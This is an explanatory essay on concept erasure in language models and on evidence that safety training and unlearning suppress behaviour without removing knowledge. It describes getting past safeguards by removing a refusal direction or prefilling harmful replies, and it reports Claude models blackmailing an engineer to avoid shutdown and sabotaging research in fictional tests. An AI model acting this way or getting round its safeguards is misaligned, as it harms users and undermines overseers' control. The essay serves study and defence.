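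He and colleagues use "conditional leakage" to mean the information about the attribute that remains among examples with the same task label. They distinguish it from "imputation", which is guessing the attribute from the task label alone. Anyone who knows the professions in the example can guess gender correctly 80% of the time without seeing a vector, and no edit to the vectors can prevent this.

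Hospitals increasingly share representations of X-rays in place of the images, for purposes such as diagnosing a collapsed lung. The representations may also compromise privacy by revealing whether the patient has a chest tube, a sign of past invasive treatment. After erasure with LEACE, an attacker who ignored the diagnosis did worse at detecting tubes than someone who guessed from the diagnosis alone, so a simple audit would have found no leak. Yet the tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. This conditional leakage also remained in all four vision models in tests on 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, and simple audits became more misleading as the association between the two attributes grew.

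TC-LEACE, an alternative from He and colleagues, equalises the means within each task label. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE, and its conditional leakage stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's. It gives up overall parity, which is reasonable if the recipient is allowed to know the diagnosis. Like LEACE, it guarantees equal means only on the data used to fit it.

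Ravfogel and colleagues had already warned in 2020 that a dataset could be guarded for gender as a whole while gender remained recoverable among the nurses in it. In their biography experiment, they therefore trained each INLP classifier on people from a single profession, chosen at random. The gap for BERT fell from 0.184 to 0.095, but accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, a larger loss than with LEACE.

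### Information that is present and information that is used

A successful probe shows that a representation contains some information, but as Belinkov warns in his review, the model may not use it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed a direct test of whether it does. They removed a property from BERT's representations with INLP and checked whether BERT became worse at predicting words. Because any edit can hurt predictions, they compared the result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

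| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Word accuracy, unedited | Random directions removed | Property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |

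A probe easily finds the start of a phrase, but removing that information did not harm BERT. Removing part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy by about a third, with most of the loss on small words such as "and" and "of". The last row is weak evidence about grammatical relations, because INLP removed 738 directions to erase them, and removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage. Across all six properties the team studied, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from removal, though six is a very small sample.

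Elazar and colleagues noted that INLP removes only linear information and may also remove features that merely correlate with the target property. When they erased part of speech from one of BERT's earlier layers, a probe could often recover most of it from later layers, so the model had evidently kept it in some other form.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, made a stronger objection. They proved that even when some coordinates carry only the concept and predict it perfectly, a probe will usually also rely on other coordinates if these correlate with the concept in the hardest cases. Standard training moves toward the boundary with the widest margin, and using the extra coordinates widens it.

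INLP can therefore project out the wrong direction. Suppose that each person's vector has a profession coordinate followed by a gender coordinate, and that a fair classifier uses only the sign of the profession coordinate. The right direction to remove is (0, 1). If the probe finds (0.6, 0.8) instead, projection turns (1, 2) into (−0.32, 0.24) and (1, −2) into (1.6, −1.2). These two people differ only in gender, and the classifier used to treat them alike. It now gives them different answers because their first coordinates have opposite signs.

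Kumar and colleagues checked this with classifiers they had trained not to use the concept, so a good removal method should not have harmed them. In one task, the classifier decided whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of words such as "no" and "never". INLP eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing whenever the concept and the right answer were correlated. Under amnesic probing, this fall in accuracy would have counted as proof that the classifier relied on the concept. Adversarial training made one of these classifiers start using the concept.

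This is a serious problem for findings that a model uses a property, such as the part-of-speech result. The comparison with random directions rules out general damage, but not damage to useful features that correlate with the property. Elazar and colleagues partly addressed this by giving BERT's final stage the part-of-speech labels as an extra input and retraining it, which restored the accuracy. The phrase-boundary result is safer, since removing too much can't explain why nothing got worse. But it shows only that BERT's final stage could do without the linear form of that information.

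LEACE reduces the collateral damage but doesn't eliminate it. Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment and found that INLP deleted 360 dimensions without completely hiding part of speech from a linear classifier, while LEACE needed to delete only 17. With LEACE, the largest effect was in BERT's eleventh layer instead of its sixth, so the choice of eraser changed the conclusion about where the model uses the information. But the difference between two class means also includes whatever correlates with the concept, which is why He and colleagues lost some diagnostic accuracy when they used LEACE.

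Kumar and colleagues also criticise the test that Elazar and Goldberg used in 2018. If the concept and the task are correlated, a fresh classifier can guess the concept from legitimate task features, so its success does not prove that removal failed. This criticism applies less to the 2018 experiments, which trained the fresh classifiers on balanced data. Kumar and colleagues' other point, that a network may not use the information a classifier can recover, does apply to them. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) accordingly scores an edit on completeness (how fully it removes the target property) and selectivity (how little it changes other properties).

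Whether the presence of information in a representation matters more than its use depends on what happens to the representation next. If the system that reads the representation stays fixed, information it doesn't use does no harm. But a new classifier can use that information, as the refitted profession classifier shows.

### Nonlinear erasure

The theorem about means extends to more flexible classifiers. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, proved that a quadratic classifier, which can also use squares and products of coordinates, is useless exactly when the classes have equal means and equal covariances. For a cubic classifier to be useless, the third moments must match too, and each higher degree adds another set of moments. Every possible classifier is useless only when the classes have identical distributions.

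The quadratic eraser, QLEACE, equalises the groups' means and covariances. In the example with values of ±1 and ±3, it would double the values in one group and multiply those in the other by two thirds, so that all values become ±2. This makes the groups indistinguishable, but it requires knowing which group each value belongs to, and in richer data, transforming the groups separately can leave a trace. Pixel values, for instance, lie between 0 and 255. Stretching each group of images differently changes the shape of the region that its images can occupy, and a sufficiently flexible network can learn to recognise these shapes.

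Quirke and Belrose saw this happen when they erased the class labels from a standard set of small images and trained networks on the result. Simple networks learned more slowly, as intended. Two modern designs also learned slowly at first, but after about 16 passes through the data their loss dropped sharply and ended up lower than on the unedited images. The eraser had added information about the labels it was supposed to hide. A version that edits all images the same way avoids this but leaves some quadratic information. They concluded that the known quadratic methods are unreliable.

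Another approach applies a fixed nonlinear transformation, called a kernel map, to the vectors and then does linear erasure in the transformed space. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) points out that this stops only classifiers that are linear in that space. It also shows that a suitable classifier can still partly recover protected attributes after several earlier nonlinear methods have been applied. The paper's own method, Obliviator, trains a series of encoders to reduce a measure of statistical dependence that is zero only if the vectors and the attribute are independent, but it has to estimate that measure from a limited sample. Removing more of the attribute also lowers accuracy on the task, though less so with representations from more capable language models.

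*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) presents a method that takes Elazar and Goldberg's 2018 result into account. It edits vectors in the direction that most confuses a nonlinear probe, but only along directions in which natural representations vary, to preserve other information. The method retrains the probe from scratch every eight rounds, because after an edit a new probe can find traces that the old one missed. In 119 settings, covering 13 language models and 40 attributes of faces, the strongest version left less of the concept recoverable than Obliviator did for the same limit on damage. This is good evidence that the method works against the probes tested, but it doesn't guarantee that it works against others.

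Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, do offer a guarantee. They train an encoder to compress a representation and a decoder to rebuild the original from the compressed version plus the concept label. If the decoder rebuilds the original perfectly and the compressed version is statistically independent of the concept, no classifier can recover the concept from it, and nothing else is lost. On the biographies, their method hid gender better than Obliviator at the same accuracy. But they acknowledge that training on a finite sample does not guarantee either condition.

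Belrose and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that no practical method can stop every nonlinear classifier from recovering a concept without destroying useful content, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could hold the concept in encrypted form, and an eraser would have to break the encryption to find it. Simai and colleagues' theorem does not refute this, because it assumes that the concept is independent of everything worth keeping. Gender and profession are not independent in real biographies, so a representation that fully preserves a person's profession also carries some information about their gender.

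## How the debiasing critique reached alignment research

Alignment researchers rarely cite Gonen and Goldberg. They mainly took tools for finding and removing directions from debiasing research, and some of the people who built those tools later studied unlearning. Alignment researchers also test fixes much as Gonen and Goldberg did, though this practice came at least partly from computer security.

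### The citation record

An early link is OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). In a short section on bias, the GPT-3 team cited Gonen and Goldberg and warned that treating mitigation purely as removing bias according to a metric has "blind spots". The warning concerned fairness rather than safety, but it kept the critique's main point that a good score can come from a poor definition of bias.

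*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) cites Gonen and Goldberg's 2019 paper in a single sentence, as a demonstration that careful evaluation matters. Łucki and colleagues conclude that current unlearning methods mostly obscure hazardous knowledge instead of eliminating it. Gonen and Goldberg had said nearly the same about gender bias, but Łucki and colleagues cite a 2024 study of toxicity instead when they call this a known flaw of safety training.

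A small search (two arXiv queries, one web query and the reference lists of four papers) found no other explicit use in AI safety and no forum post that draws the parallel. The search did not cover surveys of unlearning or papers on auditing, so there may well be others.

Two central papers on hidden knowledge don't cite Gonen and Goldberg: *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) and *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024). Lynch and colleagues do cite Belinkov's review of probing, so they knew some of the relevant language research. Deeb and Roger also don't cite INLP or LEACE.

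Fairness researchers still cite the 2019 paper, for example in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025). Some now also borrow from unlearning research. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) cites a survey that lists debiasing as a main application of unlearning, but argues that general unlearning methods can't reduce many social biases at once while preserving a model's other abilities.

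### Experiments on gender in GPT-2

Gender is convenient for testing ways to find directions in a language model, because it is easy to write pairs of sentences that differ almost only in gender. In 2022, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, described the results of trying two erasure methods on the language model GPT-2. The post, *a mystery about high dimensional concept encoding*, is very likely by Fabien Roger. This fits a follow-up on the same question, which is credited to "Fabien at SaferAI" (SaferAI is an organization that aims to audit advanced AI models).

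Roger edited GPT-2's representations about halfway through its 48 layers. One method was a single round of INLP, with a linear classifier trained to tell sentences about men from sentences about women. The other was RLACE, a later method by Ravfogel and colleagues that trains a projection and a linear classifier against each other.

Roger then trained a new classifier to detect gender and measured how strongly GPT-2 still matched "he" and "she" to the person in the sentence. On the pronoun measure, 0 means no preference, 1 is the maximum, and a negative score means the model prefers the wrong pronoun. Roger also tried reversing the component along each direction instead of removing it.

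| Direction edited | Gender detected after removal | Pronoun score after removal | Pronoun score after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0.87 | – |
| From one linear classifier | 90% | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| From RLACE | about 50% | 0.73 | −0.29 |

Removing the classifier's direction hardly affected the model. RLACE's direction mattered more, and reversing it made GPT-2 prefer the wrong pronoun. Removing that direction left a linear classifier unable to find gender at that layer, but lowered the pronoun score only to 0.73. GPT-2 therefore evidently still had access to gender in some form. The pronoun scores are rough, because Roger computed them on the same sentences used to find the directions.

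Roger's first explanation was backwards because two plots had swapped titles. In the corrected explanation, a classifier is trained to find the direction in which the two groups overlap least, which need not be the direction in which their means differ most. Suppose that gender shifts one coordinate by 10, with a standard deviation of 5 within each gender, and another by 1, with a standard deviation of only 0.1. A classifier will rely almost entirely on the second coordinate, where the groups hardly overlap. Projecting that coordinate out leaves the shift of 10, and if the values follow a bell curve, a new classifier can still be right about 84% of the time. Projecting out the line between the two group means, which here lies mostly along the first coordinate, avoids this problem.

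Roger later added that the 2022 debiasing paper by Haghighatkhah and colleagues, who had used this projection on gender, explained the puzzle that had come up in alignment research.

The first author on both the INLP and RLACE papers, who must be Ravfogel, replied below the post. Ravfogel had also found the result surprising, and explained that RLACE began as an attempt to prove INLP optimal, which turned out to be false for classification. Ravfogel also pointed to the objection by Kumar and colleagues that such methods find correlations rather than causes. Another reader thanked Ravfogel and guessed, from the age of the account, that the writer came from outside the forum's usual circle. This is a rare public exchange between the two groups of researchers.

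The follow-up moved to GPT-J, a larger model, and looked for the direction that the model itself uses rather than one that a classifier can use. Its method takes pairs of sentences such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is" and swaps the parts of their representations along a candidate direction. Training adjusts the direction until the model continues each edited sentence as it would have continued the other. The method slightly outperformed RLACE. Both generalized to harder sentences and, to some extent, to French, although the training sentences were all in English.

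Fabien then applied the method to a concept closer to alignment, whether a prompt was full of false statements, and it partly worked. He hoped such directions might help people monitor and edit language models, but he was less enthusiastic in a later note at the top of the post. The method did much worse on automatically generated training data, where approaches based on mean differences, including LEACE, still worked reasonably well. Removing the gender direction also failed to reduce bias consistently on standard benchmarks, a result similar to Gonen and Goldberg's.

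### Erasure tools in language models

LEACE is the clearest collaboration between the two groups. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit known for its open language models, developed it with academics including Ravfogel. They took the idea of guardedness from earlier work by Ravfogel and colleagues. Their theorem about equal means showed that, with suitable settings, three existing methods already guaranteed linear guardedness. One was the projection that solved Roger's puzzle, and another, Fair PCA, came from fairness research.

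The stated aims of *LEACE* were fairness and interpretability, not safety in particular. The paper also extended erasure from a single set of vectors to a whole language model by applying the eraser to each layer in turn, which made the method more useful to people studying how a model uses a concept. Łucki and colleagues cite a 2023 EleutherAI blog post by Nora Belrose, the first author of *LEACE*, on editing concepts with the difference between two means.

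Researchers have since applied projection to safety-related directions, such as one that governs whether a model refuses a request. The arithmetic is the same as in hard debiasing, but this alone doesn't show that the safety work drew on it. Projection is elementary linear algebra, and Schmidt and Bolukbasi's team had already applied it to gender independently of each other. Shared authors and citations are better evidence of influence.

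*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) provides such evidence. It doesn't cite Gonen and Goldberg, though it cites hard debiasing and INLP as earlier work on editing word vectors. Its main method, EMBER, edits a language model's embedding layer, which assigns each token (a word or part of a word) a vector before the model processes the token's context. In this respect the layer resembles word2vec. Another of the paper's methods uses projection as developed for refusal.

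EMBER first approximates the token vectors as sums of shared features, each of which belongs to only a few tokens. It then finds the features that mostly belong to tokens from text about an unwanted concept, such as Harry Potter, and subtracts them:

e′ = e − δ(y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ + …)

Here e is a token's vector, each z is an unwanted feature, y is the amount of that feature in the token, and δ sets the strength of the edit. Unlike hard debiasing, EMBER learns several directions and edits at most 0.14% of the vocabulary for each concept.

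On a version of Llama with eight billion weights, EMBER alone lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the unwanted concepts from 84.4% to 45.8%, where chance is 25%. Adding random noise of the same size to the same vectors left accuracy at 76.9%, so the direction of the edit matters. Accuracy after EMBER was still well above chance, as one would expect if the model also stores much of the knowledge elsewhere. Suslik and colleagues therefore combine EMBER with methods that edit other layers, and check the result with a retraining test based on Deeb and Roger's. The combination made the unlearned knowledge harder to restore but did not fully prevent its recovery.

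### Where the habit of testing came from

Computer security gave alignment researchers another model for their tests, because people in that field routinely attack a defense with full knowledge of how it works. To support this kind of test, Łucki and colleagues cite four papers from security and related work. One is a 2017 study by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner that defeated ten ways of detecting inputs designed to fool a classifier. It appeared two years before Gonen and Goldberg's study. Florian Tramèr, one of Łucki's co-authors, helped write the other three. Deeb and Roger credit a 2019 guide to testing defenses, by Carlini and others, with inspiring their recommendations.

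Lynch and colleagues come closest to Gonen and Goldberg's argument. They examined a model that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had trained in 2023 to forget Harry Potter. Eldan and Russinovich judged their success by how much knowledge of Harry Potter appeared in the model's continuations of text. Lynch and colleagues objected that this measure suited the method unusually well, because a high score requires terms specific to Harry Potter and the method trains the model to avoid them. Gonen and Goldberg had objected to hard debiasing on the same grounds. Lynch and colleagues seem to have rediscovered the argument independently, since nothing in the citations suggests that they took it from the debiasing literature.

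It is harder to call Deeb and Roger's work independent. They define complete removal as zero mutual information between a model's weights after unlearning and the answer to a question, which means that nothing about the answer can be inferred from the weights. *LEACE* starts from the same quantity, applied to a representation and a concept, and then uses a weaker version that depends on the chosen classifiers. Deeb and Roger don't cite it, and mutual information is standard enough that they could have got the idea elsewhere. But if Roger wrote the posts on gender, one of the two had worked with INLP and RLACE two years earlier and knew about LEACE. That experience could have shaped how they thought about hidden information, despite the missing citation.

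Ravfogel also moved into unlearning. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote with Mor Geva and others, proposed testing unlearning by inspecting a model's parameters as well as its answers, and found that existing methods mostly suppress knowledge. Łucki and colleagues cite the 2024 version, as do Deeb and Roger. Deeb and Roger cite none of the debiasing papers, but they still drew on research by Ravfogel, who had spent years removing gender from word vectors.

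## Safety training that changes behaviour and leaves capability in place

Before anyone tested unlearning in these ways, several teams had looked inside language models to see what ordinary safety training does. Safety training is usually a kind of fine-tuning, in which developers continue training a pretrained model on a much smaller set of examples, in smaller steps. The examples show which replies to give, or which of two replies people prefer. Nothing in this procedure requires the model to lose old abilities, and the teams found that it mostly keeps them.

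### A wrapper over intact abilities

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked whether fine-tuning deletes an unwanted ability, strengthens another that takes its place, or keeps the ability and slightly changes its output. To tell these apart, they needed models whose abilities they knew exactly, so they trained small models on artificial strings of letters.

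In one experiment, researchers first trained models to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. In the version with the clearest result, 99.9% of the training examples involved counting the letter a and 0.1% involved counting b. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to count b on strings that always contained exactly one more b than a, so a model could get every answer right by counting the a's and adding one. The fine-tuned models did well only on strings where this shortcut worked, and became much worse at reporting the number of a's.

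Jain and colleagues restored a model's apparently lost ability to count a's by deleting between 5 and 15 neurons, the network's individual units. The model also got worse at its new task. Deleting so few neurons could hardly teach a network to count, so the ability must have survived. A linear probe could also still read the number of a's from the model's intermediate representations. The team called the small part that training had added a "wrapper".

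These results were clearest when the learning rate was about a hundredth of the one used in pretraining. With a learning rate ten times larger, the probe recovered the count less well in the models that had rarely seen b. Those models were also slower to relearn to count a's perfectly. They took about 3,000 steps, compared with 100 to 1,000 for models that had seen b more often in pretraining and 4,500 for a model pretrained on b instead.

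A second experiment was closer to safety training. The team pretrained models to write simple children's stories with requested features, such as a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. They then trained both these models and a control model, which had never seen a twist in pretraining, to write twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for the fine-tuning method that suppressed twists best.

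| Steps of retraining | Twists learned, then suppressed | Twists never learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The two models were equally unlikely to write a twist at first, but the one that had learned to do so before picked it up faster. These percentages are rough, since all but one of the figures Jain and colleagues report for this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each may rest on as few as 16 stories. The training loss is better evidence, and for the fine-tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control models never reached.

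### Toxicity before and after preference training

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, moved from artificial tasks to a real training method and a real language model, though a small and old one, GPT-2 medium. The method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of replies. Training raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the other, both relative to a frozen copy of the original model:

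loss = −log σ(β [log(p(good)/p₀(good)) − log(p(bad)/p₀(bad))])

Here p is the model in training, p₀ is the frozen copy, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the copy. In this study, each pair contained two continuations of a Wikipedia sentence, one ordinary and one deliberately toxic.

To find where toxicity came from, the team trained a linear probe on 561,808 online comments, and it learned to recognise toxic ones with 94% accuracy. The probe's weights define a toxicity direction, much as the "he" and "she" pairs define a gender direction. The team then looked for neurons that push the model along it. In GPT-2, a neuron has two vectors, a key k and a value v, and a layer of neurons adds the following to the representation x:

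f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + …

The function f is large when x matches the key and close to zero when it doesn't, so the key determines when the neuron adds its value. The team selected the 128 value vectors closest to the toxicity direction. Several of these promoted swear words or insults.

DPO lowered the toxicity of GPT-2's continuations from 0.453 to 0.208, as scored by an automatic detector on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. But the weights barely changed. Every part of the model, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. Tiny changes in many earlier neurons added up to a shift in the representations (x), which then matched the keys of the toxic neurons less often. Lee and colleagues describe this as bypassing the toxic neurons.

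To check that these neurons still worked, the team multiplied seven of their keys by ten. Toxicity rose back to 0.458, slightly above its original level, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. This is good evidence that the model could still produce toxic text, but weaker evidence about how DPO had worked, because multiplying the keys by ten changes them much more than undoing the training would.

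A later paper, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), showed that the bypass was only a small part of the explanation. Yang, Sondej and colleagues took four original models and set only their toxic neurons to the activity they had after DPO. If DPO worked by quieting these neurons, toxicity should have fallen about as far as it did after training. The 256 most toxic neurons accounted for 24% of the reduction in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma.

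The rest came from small shifts across the whole network. Between 52% and 58% of neurons moved in the less toxic direction, and the others moved the opposite way and cancelled part of the effect. Yang and colleagues matched or nearly matched DPO by copying only the helpful shifts, which they sorted into four groups. Since these groups contain every neuron with a helpful shift, the match confirms that the effect is spread out but doesn't explain much about it.

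This correction doesn't affect Lee and colleagues' broader conclusion, because the value vectors in all four models still had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the originals. It does change what the wrapper looks like, because Jain and colleagues had found a few neurons that could be deleted, whereas DPO made small changes almost everywhere. Lee and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that DPO's penalty for drifting from the original model causes the difference, since ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty and can make large changes in one place.

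### The first few tokens

Another way to gauge how much safety training changes a model is to look at where in its replies the change occurs. Refusals often begin the same way. When Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful requests to the chat version of Llama 2, 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

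Starting a reply with a refusal greatly reduces harmful replies even from a base model, meaning one that has only been pretrained. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Gemma, the figure fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. In ordinary text, people who decline to do something rarely go on to do it, and the models had learned this pattern in pretraining. Safety training can therefore reduce harmful replies by teaching a model little more than the opening.

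Some simple arithmetic shows why this can look better than it is. The probability of a particular harmful reply is

P(first token) × P(all the rest, given the first token)

If training reduces the probability that a model starts a harmful reply to zero, the model will never produce one on its own, even if it would still always complete one that had been started for it.

To see whether real models had taken the shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions at each position of a harmful answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ:

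D = Σ p(token) log(p(token)/q(token))

The sum runs over every possible next token, where p is the chat model's probability for that token and q is the base model's. D is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical. In both Llama and Gemma, D was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

They blame the training data. The refusals people write as examples don't begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch to refusing. When training rewards a model for its own replies, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces harmful openings, so it has little chance to learn to recover from them.

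Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a reason based on the learning process. Once a refusal has begun, even the base model can predict how it will continue, so training on the later tokens changes the model little. When a model learns to imitate an example, the update to the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. This factor is 0.98 for a surprising first token with p = 0.02, but only 0.02 for a predictable later token with p = 0.98. Lyu and colleagues proved that if later tokens are nearly certain and the training steps are small enough, both imitation and DPO leave the later probabilities close to those of the base model.

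Real text is less predictable than the theorem assumes. In two Llama models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but the team puts typical values at around 0.5, where the push from training is still half its maximum. So the theory is better at explaining why training favours early tokens than why later ones would stay the same.

To train for depth directly, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on examples in which a refusal follows up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The model then diverged more from the base model at later token positions and became far less likely to continue a harmful answer that someone else had started. It remained nearly as useful, winning 49.5% of comparisons with a reference model, down from 51.8%.

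Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, trained on preference pairs sorted from easy to hard. A pair counts as easy if the untrained model's answer is closer to the safe reply than to the unsafe one. Training runs in three stages, and each stage uses the previous stage's model as its frozen copy.

Their measure of depth is simpler than the divergence, because it follows only the tokens of an actual unsafe reply:

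δ(t) = log p_before(yₜ) − log p_after(yₜ)

Here yₜ is the token at position t, and both probabilities are conditional on the request and all earlier tokens. A positive δ means training made the unsafe token less likely. If the probability falls from 10% to 0.1%, δ is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6.

The team applied this to 200 unsafe replies and three models whose original safety training had been removed. At positions 20 to 100, mean suppression was 3.3 after standard DPO, which made a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 after the curriculum, which made it about 8,000 times less likely. On three sets of harmful requests unlike the training data, the curriculum reduced harmful replies from 23.5% to 9.9%, with little effect on general ability.

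The figure of 3.3 means that the effect of standard DPO already extended well past the opening of the reply. One likely reason is that DPO lowers the probability of the whole unsafe reply, whereas imitation only teaches the refusal. The test replies also came from the same collection as the training data, where suppression should be strongest. Part of the rise to 9.0 may come from updating the frozen copy during training, which lets the model drift further from its starting point. The study does not separate this from the effect of the ordering on δ.

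How far into a reply the training reaches is also different from how deeply it changes the model. A low probability at position 80 describes only the output, and a model can give an answer a low probability while storing everything needed to write it. When testers started a harmful reply for the curriculum-trained models, they still continued it in 15% to 29% of cases, compared with 34% to 60% for standard DPO. This was a clear improvement, but some of the knowledge was evidently still accessible.

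A model whose safety training looks shallow from its outputs may still register, deep into a harmful answer, that the answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn at various points in harmful and harmless replies, then applied linear probes to the representation there. The probes could separate the two kinds of reply more easily the further a reply had gone. The signal was much weaker in the tokens of the reply itself. As with the phrase boundaries that Elazar and colleagues erased from BERT, information can be present without having much effect on what the model does next.

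### Directions for a trait and for a safeguard

In 2024, researchers found that refusal in many chat models depends on a single internal direction, and that disrupting it removes refusals but leaves the model's knowledge intact. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev, 2025) builds on this finding, groups this intervention with linear concept erasure, and cites *LEACE* as another example.

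The refusal direction carries the safeguard itself, whereas the gender direction in word vectors was only one sign of a diffuse trait. Removing the refusal direction lets the model use its harmful knowledge, which is stored elsewhere in the model and probably spread widely.

Hard debiasing deletes some of the gender information in a word vector, but a classifier can still read gender directly from what remains. Safety training, by contrast, can succeed on every test of behaviour without deleting anything, because it adds a new response on top of what the model already knows. The model may then show no sign of its harmful knowledge until the safeguard fails.

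The toxicity direction that Lee and colleagues found with their probe is a closer counterpart to the gender direction, because it too measured a diffuse trait. When Yang and colleagues subtracted it from the last layer of GPT-2, toxicity fell from 0.545 to 0.310 on their detector, while DPO lowered it to 0.210. Removing the most obvious direction reduced toxicity but left much of it in place, as had happened with gender.

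Teo and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that every trait has such a neat direction. They trained linear probes to tell positive from negative emotion in models of different sizes, and the probes did clearly better when the representations had more than about 2,000 dimensions. Gender already had a usable direction in vectors with 300 dimensions. They tested emotion because the smaller models had no safety-trained versions, so extending the result to safety is a plausible guess.

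### How far alignment training generalizes

The wrapper experiments and the work on shallow alignment used small models or fairly simple refusal training. More recent experiments suggest that some alignment training has much further-reaching effects, at least on behaviour. The most detailed evidence comes from the AI company Anthropic, whose Claude models had sometimes taken harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to train this behaviour out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.

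| Added training data | Size in tokens | Harmful actions in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions and reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, but more of it | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues first generated about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test, all showing an AI behaving well, but training on these helped surprisingly little. Examples in which the AI also explained its values worked much better. However, training on situations like the test did not improve results on separate automated audits, which look for many other kinds of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer. Gonen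 and Goldberg made the same objection to debiasing methods that reduce the projection used to measure bias.

In the advice data, a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, whereas in the test the AI itself has to act, using software tools. Training on the advice still matched the best result from test-like data with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and it produced the best overall score on the audits. These results depended on the quality of the advice. In a final step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the team skipped this step, the rate of harmful actions rose to 19%.

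Another experiment trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. None of these were about blackmail, but the model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. Improvements of this kind also survived later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own actions. This counts against the simplest wrapper account, under which further training on something else might easily bring the old behaviour back.

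But one of the team's observations fits the idea of a wrapper fairly well. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in a test of research sabotage when the AI in the story was not called Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that safety training had tied good behaviour to the Claude character, and that without that character the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs.

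The documents a model is trained on before safety training can also change what it learns from that training. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models went through identical alignment training but ended up with different values because they had first been trained on different documents about how they were meant to behave. The same examples of good behaviour are compatible with more than one principle, and the earlier documents seem to influence which one the model learns.

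*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides further evidence that improvements can carry over. In the study, AI agents designed training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Existing benchmarks already measure these problems well, so the results are weaker evidence about failures that nobody has thought to measure.

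The matter is not settled within Anthropic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement, published seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, covers more than the methods that Kutasov and colleagues singled out because they worked. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also saw narrow results whenever they trained on cases close to the test. Lindsey adds that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to tell from a model's text alone how broadly training has changed it. The team is therefore doing more to monitor internal activity directly.

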